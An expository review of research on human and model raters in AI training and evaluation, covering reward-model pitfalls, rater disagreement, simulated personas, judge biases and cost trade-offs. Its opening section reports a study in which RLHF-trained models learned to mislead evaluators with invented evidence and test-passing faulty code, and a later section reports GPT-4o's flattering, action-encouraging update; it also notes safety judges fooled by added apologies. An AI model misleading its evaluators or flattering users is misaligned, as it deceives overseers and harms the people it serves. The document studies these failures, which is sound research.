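Training a model on human judgments rewards whatever people approve of, including convincing mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how much harder this training makes a model's mistakes to spot. One model answered questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Human evaluators judged samples from before and after training. For the answers, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question and could read the story. For the programs, ten computing or engineering students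 had ten minutes per program.

The training rewards came from inexpensive imitations of human judgment. For the story questions, the team used two reward models, one trained on verdicts about similar arguments and one on the general preferences of chatbot users. No suitable collection of verdicts existed for programs, so the team watched its evaluators work and found that they typically ran two or three simple tests. The team therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests available.

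| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after the model's training, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. They worked at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes on stories both times and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

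Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since criticized the training itself in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable for the model. The reward models received none of the story text. Under these conditions, a model can't learn to answer correctly, though it can learn to sound correct. After they fixed these problems for the version with general preferences and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

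When Chandna and colleagues put the original faults back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The choice of model or some other change must therefore have mattered too. They tested only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human evaluations. Human judgments aren't always the scarcest input. Each of their training runs took eight high-end processors about three days, and they cite a tight computing budget as one reason they didn't do more. The original study used 150 hours of human work, which would have cost about $9,000 if every evaluator had earned the top rate.

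This criticism makes the study weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. Its human results still show that people often accept a well-argued wrong answer when they are short of time. A QuALITY story has about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and takes about 15 minutes to read. Letting evaluators read the whole story would have made each verdict cost about five times as much. Low pay per judgment and short time limits can therefore produce errors that more patient raters would avoid.

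Synthetic raters share part of this weakness if someone builds it into them. The two easy tests agreed with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63. A free program could therefore imitate people's shortcuts, but only after the researchers had seen people use them.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

In experiments on choice blindness, people choose between two things and the experimenter secretly swaps the one they picked for the other. Many don't notice, and explain why they preferred the one they had rejected. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this with the kind of comparison used to train reward models. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers, picking the better one and then explaining their choice on a new page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected answer as their choice.

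Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One participant had picked an answer that connected the name "morning star" with the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate. Some people described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards but had let most of them pass, and some explanations fitted the original choice better than the answer on the screen. A few of those who seemed not to notice may have noticed without saying so.

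Wu then told fifteen model judges, in a friendly tone, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine of them accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. When the models had first given only their choice, without reasons, four of the fifteen accepted significantly more false claims. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but six models still noticed the false claim nearly every time.

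On this evidence, most model judges don't share the human weakness, and a team that relied on them would probably conclude that it hardly exists. But the test was easier for the models, because they still had both answers and their own earlier choice in the conversation, while people had to rely on memory. A person who could scroll back would surely have caught more swaps.

The models had a different weakness. When Wu reported their choice correctly but pressed them to change it, they usually did, at a median rate of 91% across thirteen models. Wu didn't put people under the same pressure, so the study doesn't show whether they would have resisted more.

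The experiment shows that an explanation written later is poor evidence that the rater had a settled preference. The 91% figure isn't an error rate for training data, because a normal labeling platform records the choice when the rater makes it and doesn't swap the answers afterwards. Unsettled preferences matter most for close comparisons. When Wu reversed 30% of the labels used to train reward models, reversing labels on the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while doing so for the clearest pairs left it largely intact.

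### Human judgments that cost almost nothing

ChatGPT's users can rate any answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI doesn't pay them for it. In April 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so OpenAI could collect far more of these ratings than it could buy from trained raters.

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened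 the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It also notes that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

Tests before the release had looked good. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reaction and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. The experts' judgments were few, vague and expensive, but closer to the truth than the users' cheaper and more numerous ones.

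This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company published no experiment separating the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes. It also admits that its release checks included no test for flattery, so the clicks were only part of the failure.

People who click to rate an answer are also judging something addressed to them. A paid rater or model judge reading someone else's conversation isn't being flattered, and may recognize the flattery more easily. Model judges are useful for detecting flattery when a researcher asks them to look for it, as in Anthropic's Petri audits, but they can't show how much a user enjoys it or whether the user will regret acting on it a month later.

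### Whether researchers have neglected these errors

In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write that the cognitive and social properties of human judgments in alignment "remain strikingly under-examined". The paper, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, names five bottlenecks in human supervision. People make biased judgments that depend on context, hold values that differ and conflict, work slowly and with limited attention, struggle to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and struggle to verify work that requires expertise they lack.

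Recchia and colleagues found little empirical work on cognitive biases in scalable oversight. They also knew of no public test in which a supervision method had beaten simply showing people a leading model's answer and letting them decide. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, notes that decades of research on biased judgment have "rarely been applied" to evaluating open-ended text.

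These authors have an interest in the conclusion, since they study human judgment or want others to. The workshop proposal describes itself as a call to arms and promises information about funding from the institute. Their claim is also narrower than it may sound, because researchers outside alignment have studied these errors at length. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Research that connects this knowledge with the training and supervision of advanced models seems to be missing.

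UK AISI's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, lists open questions including whether developers should give more weight to verdicts that raters feel sure about, and whether giving raters more time to think improves training, given that slower raters produce fewer judgments. The agenda also recommends having people stand in for language models in experiments that test supervision methods the models can't yet carry out.

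Researchers still run large studies with people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) used 19,145 participants to measure how well seven models changed political views. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for four weeks to get used to it and then for the eight-week experiment. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

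Views in that group shifted by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation, the kind that most earlier studies had paid people to have, shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The main reason for the difference was that the subject seldom came up in that group, and 40% never encountered it. Velez and colleagues conclude that the usual short experiments probably overstate the political danger. A brief paid conversation is also a cheap substitute for ordinary use, so researchers who save money this way can get a misleading answer even without replacing people with models.

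Cheap model judgments also helped this study. The team had a small Claude model check whether each mention of basic income sounded natural, and the software could remove forced mentions before the participant saw them. People in the persuasion group held more than 92,000 conversations, too many for researchers to screen by hand in real time.

These persuasion studies don't make up for the lack of research on errors in judging AI, but they show that researchers can find the money for thousands of participants when a question interests them and their funders. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the institute's paper, had already asked for more research on human judges in 2019, before cheap model judges were available. Their low price therefore can't have started the neglect, though it may have prolonged it.

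## Disagreement between people and the uniformity of synthetic raters

Raters can disagree about which of two answers is better for three reasons. They may make mistakes, such as misreading an answer or pressing the wrong button. They may interpret an ambiguous question differently. Or they may want different things from an AI system. More careful raters make fewer mistakes and clearer wording removes ambiguity, but raters who want different things can still disagree.

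### One split vote, three explanations

Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B, and 60 of them choose A.

| Cause | What lies behind the vote | If the same people vote again | If someone clarifies the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | Everyone prefers A but picks wrongly 40% of the time | About 48 people change their vote | Still about 60 to 40 |
| Ambiguity | 60 people read the question one way and 40 the other | Hardly anyone changes | Everyone agrees |
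| Values | 60 people want A and 40 want B | Hardly anyone changes | Still 60 to 40 |

A single round of voting gives the same result in every row. A reward model trained on those votes would score A about 0.4 higher than B, the difference at which the formula in the first section predicts 60% of votes for A. If people disagree because their values differ, this mild preference for A may describe none of the 100 people. The score difference still reflects the minority, since a unanimous vote would have made it much larger. A consistent synthetic rater that sides with the majority picks A every time, so its data contain no sign of the 40 people who wanted B.

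Losing that trace can change which answer wins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys alignment research that uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn conflicting preferences into one decision. One result is that an idealized reward model, which has unlimited data and can give each answer any score, ranks answers by Borda count, the average share of votes an answer gets against the alternatives. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers in the order A, C, B, and the other 40% rank them C, B, A. A gets 60% of the votes against either rival, an average of 60%. C, which nobody ranks last, gets 40% against A and 100% against B, an average of 70%, and comes first. But if the researchers reduce each comparison to its majority verdict before training, A wins both of its comparisons and comes first. A synthetic rater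 that always sides with the majority has the same effect.

Researchers were already removing disagreement from human votes. Halpern and colleagues point out that many prominent systems learned from majority verdicts, with the size of the majority discarded as noise. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) go further in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They assume that every comparison has a hidden true answer, estimate each rater's reliability from how often they give it, and reduce the influence of contested pairs. An evenly split vote gets a weight of one half, and a unanimous one gets a weight of up to one. They list conflicting personal preferences among the causes of disagreement and describe the true answer as a statistical device, but a rater who carefully and consistently holds a minority view will still look unreliable by this method.

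Researchers need more than one vote from each person to tell the causes apart. According to Halpern and colleagues, a single comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person are enough under some assumptions. Researchers also need many people per question. Estimating a split to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 people, or $30 per question at AlpacaFarm's prices, while a single verdict from a model judge costs 1.2 cents. The price gap is therefore about 2,500 to 1 for research on disagreement, compared with 25 to 1 for a single verdict.

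### How the choice of raters changes the ranking

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to record who prefers what. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, surveyed their backgrounds and values, and asked each to hold six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider. The team collected 8,011 conversations with 21 models and more than 68,000 rated answers. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so their pay came to about £16,000, or 23 pence per rated answer.

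The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the US, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. The ranking also depended on the subject. Claude 2 did well when people could talk about anything but badly when the topic was controversial, while an open model called Zephyr did the reverse. Some of the regional differences may be due to chance, because rankings based on 100 people were very noisy. People in different regions also chose somewhat different topics. But people still rated the models differently when they asked almost the same question, such as whether God exists.

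Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. They drew 100 people at random from their US sample, took the model those people rated highest, and checked how well it suited the others. When all 100 were men, the choice suited the population less well than when the group was representative. When all 100 were white, it suited the population better on average, but non-white participants were worse off. Even the most popular model, shown beside three others, had only a 45% chance of being a US participant's first choice, compared with 25% by chance.

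A developer who replaces the human raters with one model judge is also deciding whose preferences count, but has no list of participants to check that decision against.

### Models that play people

An obvious remedy is to have the model imitate many different people. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, using 3,200 human participants, 16 identities and four models, including GPT-4. They asked each model to speak as, for example, a woman or a person with impaired vision living in America, and collected 100 free-text answers per identity and question. For comparison, they asked members of each group to answer as themselves and outsiders to answer as members of the group.

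The models' answers often resembled outsiders' imitations of a group more than what its members wrote. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about not being able to see the crowds at the border. For the question about what life is like for members of the group, Wang and colleagues made 24 comparisons per identity, using six similarity measures for each of four models. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of the comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The researchers suggest that online text seldom states its author's identity, so text that mentions a group is often written by someone outside it.

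The simulated answers were also too alike. The team sorted answers into five categories, and 100 answers from GPT-4 typically fell into only three. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, turned the answers into gibberish before they became as varied as people's. This is probably because training rewards a model for predicting the most probable text, which favors a group's typical answer over its unusual ones.

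The annotation tasks, such as explaining whether a message is toxic, were the most relevant to alignment. The models didn't misportray groups on these tasks, because identity made little difference to anyone's answers. But the models' answers were still less varied than people's. The experiments date from 2023, and the team expected newer models trained in the same way to have the same problems.

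The strongest results in favor of simulation come from giving the model much more information about each person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys and repeated them two weeks later. The model then predicted each person's answers to questions it hadn't seen them answer. The study has since been updated with Claude Opus 5.5.

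| Prediction of a person's survey answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

A simulation that knew only someone's age, race, politics and the like did hardly better than one that treated everybody as the same person. Using interviews and surveys together closed more than half of the gap between the simulation's accuracy and the person's own consistency. It also restored some of the missing variety, raising the standard deviation of simulated answers from 70% of the human value to 87%. But the simulated people were still too predictable. The average correlation between their attitudes and their political ideology was 0.38, compared with 0.26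 for the real participants and 0.57 for the demographic simulations.

Better models won't necessarily solve the problem. Park and colleagues report that the older GPT-4o, unlike Claude Opus 5.5, reduced the spread very little when given demographic facts. Their method still starts with paying people, at $60 each or about $63,000 in all, though the results can be reused for many questions, and a fifth of the interview text gave most of the benefit. The participants answered questions about politics, religion and family rather than judging AI answers, so the study doesn't show whether an interview predicts someone's preferences between AI answers. GPT-4o's failure to imitate individual debate judges is a reason to doubt that it would, but the model had only the judges' demographic details and a few of their beliefs.

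Interviews may be unnecessary if the aim is to predict groups rather than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a model that got the direction of differences between groups right in 84.3% of 400 cases from opinion surveys, with showing no difference scored as half a point. On questions held out of training, about 4.5% of the simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.6% if the national figures had been used for every group. The improvement is modest, and the questions came from survey families the model had trained on.

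### Do different models make different mistakes?

Another way to get variety is to ask several models and count their votes. This helps only as far as their errors differ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. One hundred people had already labeled each item, and Kohli counted a verdict as an error if it differed from the human majority. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

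n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. On the main dataset ρ was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2. Adding more models of the same sort could never raise that above 1/ρ, or 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model and a predicted 94% for independent judges. On 51 of 1,000 items all nine models were wrong, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. By the same measure, human raters were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three datasets.

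More capable models may be more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same among model judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of one set of comparisons, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using different companies' models didn't help much, since errors were about as correlated across companies as among three of Google's models. Combining leading models with small open ones helped, because the two groups made different mistakes.

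The evidence on this point is mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling for online shops, found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges based on the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so mixing families helped somewhat in that setting.

| Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: 9 models, 7 developers | 0.39 | 2.2 |
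| *SynthAVE*: 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: 5 small open models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: 3 leading models, 3 companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: 6 leading and 5 small models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Independent errors would make a panel of models more accurate, but they wouldn't represent the 40 people who wanted B. Models that err at random sometimes choose B, but on arbitrary questions. People with different values prefer B on many related questions, and a researcher needs that pattern to recognize them as a group. Flipping a quarter of a rater's verdicts, which was enough to reproduce over-optimization in AlpacaFarm, imitates the amount of human disagreement without the pattern.

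### What research on pluralism uses as data

Alignment researchers still study disagreement between people. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that train separate reward models for different groups, adapt a model to each user, or present several views side by side. Much of this work has been published since 2023. But their survey's main results are theorems, which need no raters. Empirical work often relies on existing labels. Kohli's 2026 experiment, for example, was possible because another team had published 100 human labels per item in 2020.

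Some of the newest work uses simulation-augmented generation, in which an AI system consults simulated members of the public before answering a contentious question. Consulting all of them would be slow, so Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, developed a way to select a few, such as 10 out of 1,000, to represent the rest. Under their rule, a group making up 40% of the population can claim four of the ten places if its members all think highly of some response, a protection they would not have under a majority vote. The team proved that this guarantee extends approximately to real populations, and that the approximation is better the more closely the simulations resemble the people. But the team had no human ratings of the responses, so its experiments tested only whether the selected few represented the other simulations.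 If those simulations are as uniform as the ones Wang and colleagues studied, even a perfectly fair selection would leave out real minorities.

For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 much-cited papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. They found that 91% named no particular group whose values the system should follow, and that only 29 papers gave the number of raters. They see a trend towards "alignment without humans", in which researchers replace people with models because people are expensive, slow or, in some researchers' view, unreliable about their own preferences.

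The review is good evidence that alignment researchers rarely say whose values they mean, but weaker evidence of why. It doesn't compare papers from before and after model judges became cheap. Its counts of raters are also shaky. The reviewers agreed about rater counts 64% of the time, hardly more than chance, and their statement that 77% of papers with human raters omitted the number is inconsistent with 29 out of 94. The habit also predates cheap model judges. Smart and colleagues quote the developers of InstructGPT, who paid people for their labels and acknowledged in 2022 that the model reflected the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers".

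PRISM's £16,000 in pay suggests that a university team with a grant can still afford to collect new human data. Recruiting a representative sample was harder. Prolific could supply samples matched to the census only for the UK and the US, so Kirk and colleagues set up 33 separate studies for other countries. Their participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English. Kirk and colleagues say that other researchers take preferences from sites such as Reddit or simulate people instead, partly because collecting such data is complex and costly.

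## Who does the judging in published papers

Smart and colleagues saw alignment research moving away from human raters, but their review couldn't show whether this began when model judges became cheap. Three studies from 2026 provide year-by-year counts for the related field of text generation, which includes summarizing documents, translating and holding conversations. The studies count different things, so their results seem to conflict.

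### Three counts

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examines evaluation methods in 3,334 language-technology papers from 2020 to 2025. Fewer than 1% of the papers used model judges before 2023, and 46% did in 2025. The share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. The team began with 14,171 papers from four conferences. Three language models labeled each paper for whether it generated text and whether it used automatic scores, model judges or human evaluation. The team took the majority label and had a fourth model check it. They then kept papers on 30 common tasks, excluding tasks whose output a computer can check, such as classification. When researchers read 110 papers themselves, their labels matched the models' labels in 95% of cases for model judges and 90% for human evaluation.

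Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026), in *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, searched 24,291 papers from 1952 to 2025 for phrases that suggest human evaluation, such as "Mechanical Turk", or model judging, such as a model's name followed by a verb like "rates". In every year since 2018, between 34% and 42% of papers reported human evaluation, and a statistical test showed no trend in that share between 2015 and 2025. The number of papers reporting human evaluation grew from about 550 a year in 2018–2019 to over 650 in 2025. The number with model judges rose from 19 in 2023 to 109 in 2024 and 224 in 2025.

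Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, used keywords and three language models to search 9,172 conference papers for those on long-form generation, which they defined as writing free-form text, excluding translation and computer code. The totals below add up their figures for each conference.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 2,314 | 2,810 | 4,048 |
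| Long-form generation papers | 731 | 871 | 2,018 |
| Long-form papers with human evaluation | 446 | 573 | 872 |
| Their share of all papers | 19% | 20% | 22% |
| Their share of long-form papers | 61% | 66% | 43% |

The levels are approximate. People checked 356 of the papers the models had selected and found that 72 either weren't about long-form generation or had no human evaluation.

### How all three can be true

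In the long-form count, the number of papers with human evaluation nearly doubled from 2023 to 2025, and their share of all papers rose slightly. Their share of long-form papers fell by 18 percentage points, because long-form generation grew from about a third of all papers to half. The number of long-form papers without human evaluation went from 285 in 2023 to 298 in 2024 and 1,146 in 2025. If long-form papers had used human evaluation as often in 2025 as in 2023, about 1,230 would have included it that year instead of 872.

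Machine translation explains part of the difference between the other two counts. Over half of the papers that Schmidtová and colleagues examined are about translation, compared with only a quarter of those in Yang and colleagues' study. Translation researchers have long relied on automatic scores and hardly used model judges before 2025, so a collection made up mostly of their papers will show little change.

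The search for phrases also misses many papers that use model judges. Schmidtová and colleagues found 352 papers that used a model judge, while Yang and colleagues found 679 in a collection one-seventh the size. The larger collection has no workshop papers after 2022. Workshop papers tend to use human evaluation less often, so their absence may hide a small decline in its use.

This evidence does not show that model judges caused the decline. Papers with model judges became more than five times as common in 2024, but the share of long-form papers with human evaluation rose that year. Yang and colleagues found that papers with a model judge were 28% more likely to include human evaluation than papers without one, after adjusting for year, task and conference. They conclude that the growth of model judges does not mean that they are replacing human evaluation.

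That conclusion goes too far. Many papers without a model judge report only automatic scores, and their authors may never have considered paying people. Authors who use a model judge care about qualities that automatic scores miss, so many might have hired people if no model had been available. To measure displacement, we would need to know what they would have done without one. After adjustment, human evaluation was also 14% less likely in 2025 than in 2020, though this difference is barely significant.

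### Model judges without a human check

Yang and colleagues counted 679 papers that used model judges, of which 246 (36%) reported no human evaluation. Schmidtová and colleagues put the figure at 39%. Because the two teams used very different methods, their agreement makes a figure between a third and two-fifths fairly credible.

Some papers use both human and model raters without comparing them. Yang and colleagues found an explicit comparison in only 254 of the 679 papers (37%). Another 179 used both but reported no comparison, although in about three-quarters of these, people and models had judged at least one of the same qualities. Their authors already had the human judgments, so cost can't explain why they didn't report how well the two agreed. Schmidtová and colleagues found that about 53% of papers with model judges mention some human validation or checking, but a mention is a lower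 standard than a reported comparison.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found a median of two human evaluators in the studies it reviewed and called the lack of bias testing the most significant gap in their methods.

Human evaluations are usually small. Mei and colleagues analyzed 284 papers by hand, and among those that reported the numbers, the median was three raters and 170 samples. If each rater judged every sample, that would be 510 judgments, or about $150 at AlpacaFarm's price for crowdworkers. The wage is therefore a weak reason to leave human raters out of an evaluation that ordinary crowdworkers could do. Experts would cost far more, and half of the papers that described their raters had recruited experts.

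Some authors cite money as a reason for using a model as the judge. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), which trains models to refuse harmful requests, used GPT-4o as its safety judge and cited universities' limited annotation budgets. It also cited GPT-4o's consistency, its agreement with people in earlier work, and other researchers' use of model judges. Once model judges are standard, authors have a reason to use them even if they can afford human annotators.

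### The missing count for alignment

These three counts cover text generation, and there seems to be no equivalent for alignment. *Position* (2024), a systematic review of research on aligning people and AI, classified the values researchers use and the ways they build those values into systems, but doesn't appear to have counted who did the judging. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) estimated that 9% of papers at two large AI conferences collected data from people in 2021 to 2023. That figure covers AI research in general, mostly from before cheap model judges were available.

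The text-generation counts give a few hints about alignment research. In research on dialogue, Yang and colleagues found that model judges, unlike human raters, often assessed helpfulness and freedom from toxicity, two common concerns in alignment. Mei and colleagues' 284 papers with human evaluation included 26 on safety and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). So some safety researchers still use people, but we can't tell from these figures what share do. Many alignment papers also appear elsewhere, including in company reports.

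Counting who does the judging in alignment papers would be affordable, since language models did most of the reading for two of the three studies. Researchers would still need to check a sample themselves. Schmidtová and colleagues tried using a small language model to extract details from papers, but abandoned it because it missed too many.

### Biases of the judges

Researchers also began to study model judges themselves. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) made an early case for using them, arguing that human preferences are costly and laborious to collect. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), that paper was also among the first to describe two of their biases, favoring an answer because of its position or because the judge wrote it. Later researchers described many more biases.

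Researchers measure position bias by showing a judge the same two answers in both orders. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in five languages, found that they favored the first answer in every language. In 19% of English comparisons, they chose whichever answer came first in both orders, and in 2% they chose whichever came second. Only 60% of their verdicts stayed the same when the answers switched places. The judges included older or small models such as GPT-4o-mini, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

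Length bias is harder to measure because a longer answer may be better. *PRIMEAPE* therefore compared the judges' preference for longer answers with people's. GPT-4o-mini's preference was 11.3 points stronger than people's, while that of the small model Qwen2.5-7B was 1.9 points weaker. Correcting for length without human data can make a judge worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried this on a set of summaries where people scored longer ones higher, and the corrected judge was worse at finding the best summaries.

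A similar problem affects measurements of self-preference, since a model that ranks its own answers first may simply write the best ones. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) separates self-preference from answer quality by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank other judges give the same answer. If a model ranks its answers 1.5 on average and the other judges rank them 2.1, the difference of 0.6 measures its self-preference.

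*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) argues that researchers have studied whether model judges are consistent much more than whether they measure what they are supposed to. Price may be part of the reason. Testing for position bias takes one more call to the model, but testing whether a model applies the label "harmful" as people do requires human judgments. Consistency is also easier to define, so price is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The paper cites experiments in which small changes to harmful outputs led safety judges to rate up to 100% of them as safe. In some cases, the only change was an added apology.

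In a later paper, *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) worry that easy access to model judges removes "good friction", the work of defining what to measure and checking the measurement. They propose 45 questions for researchers to answer when using a model judge.

### Testing whether a model can replace a person

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues built JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had already judged. They gave 11 models the same tasks, mostly with the original human instructions. For yes-or-no and category judgments, they measured the models' agreement with people using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

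GPT-4o's agreement with human judgments averaged a kappa of 0.28, but varied widely by task. It was 0.84 on ordinary questions about which answer followed an instruction better, 0.58 on versions designed to mislead a judge, and 0.01 on medical safety. On a set of conversations rated for safety, it was −0.24, worse than chance, though an individual human rater's agreement with the group was also only 0.27. Some models refused to judge sensitive material, and the team replaced missing verdicts with random ones, which pulls kappa towards zero. On graded judgments, models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. They also agreed with people more about human writing than about machine writing. These results come from 2024 models, but they show why good agreement on one task is weak support for using a judge on another.

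In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) developed a test that gives a yes-or-no answer for each task. At least three people judge the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out each person in turn and checks on each item whether that person or the model agrees better with the others.

Suppose that Anna and the model do equally well on 65 of 100 items, Anna does better on 20 and the model does better on 15. Anna is at least as good as the model on 85% of the items, and the model is at least as good as Anna on 80%. The model can still win, because the test subtracts an allowance from the human score to reflect the higher cost of people. The suggested allowance is 10 percentage points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled raters and 20 for experts. If Anna is an expert, her score drops to 65%, and the model's 80% is significantly higher. If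 she is a crowdworker, her score drops to 75%, and the difference could be chance. A model passes if it beats at least half of the people, after a correction for making several comparisons. The relative price of people and models therefore helps determine whether a model counts as an acceptable substitute.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed the test with at least one prompting method. The exception was MT-Bench, in which experts compared two chatbots' conversations, a task much like the comparisons used to train reward models. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the majority 68% of the time, and pairs of experts agreed 66% of the time.

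For category judgments, the ideal judge by the test's measure provably always gives the majority's verdict. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a model can reproduce disagreement between people, though the paper includes a suggested modification for subjective tasks. A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (2026), works when different people have judged different items. Models passed it in about half of the cases tried, and the result depended mainly on the task. Either test needs only a few hundred human judgments, which would cost about $100 with crowdworkers.

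### Combining many cheap judgments with a few human ones

A model that isn't good enough to replace people can still make their judgments go further. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to estimate an average from many model judgments and a small random sample that people have also judged. Let f be the model's verdict and Y the human one. N items have only a model verdict, and n items have both. The estimate is

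average of f over the N items − average of (f − Y) over the n items

The second term measures how far the model is off on average, and subtracting it removes the bias. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y)/n + variance of f/N)

Suppose a model judge calls 30% of 10,000 answers harmful. People and the model both judge another 400. The model flags 120 of these and people flag 100. The model wrongly flags 30 answers and misses 10 harmful ones. It therefore overestimates the harmful share by (30 − 10)/400, or 5 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 30% − 5%, or 25%. The margin of error is 3.2 points, compared with 4.2 for the 400 human judgments alone. People would have to judge about 708 answers to reach the same precision without the model.

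Whether using the model saves money depends on who the human judges are. At AlpacaFarm's prices, another 308 crowdworker judgments would cost $92 and the 10,400 model judgments would cost $125, so hiring more crowdworkers would be slightly cheaper. With lawyers at $33 a judgment, using the model would save about $10,000.

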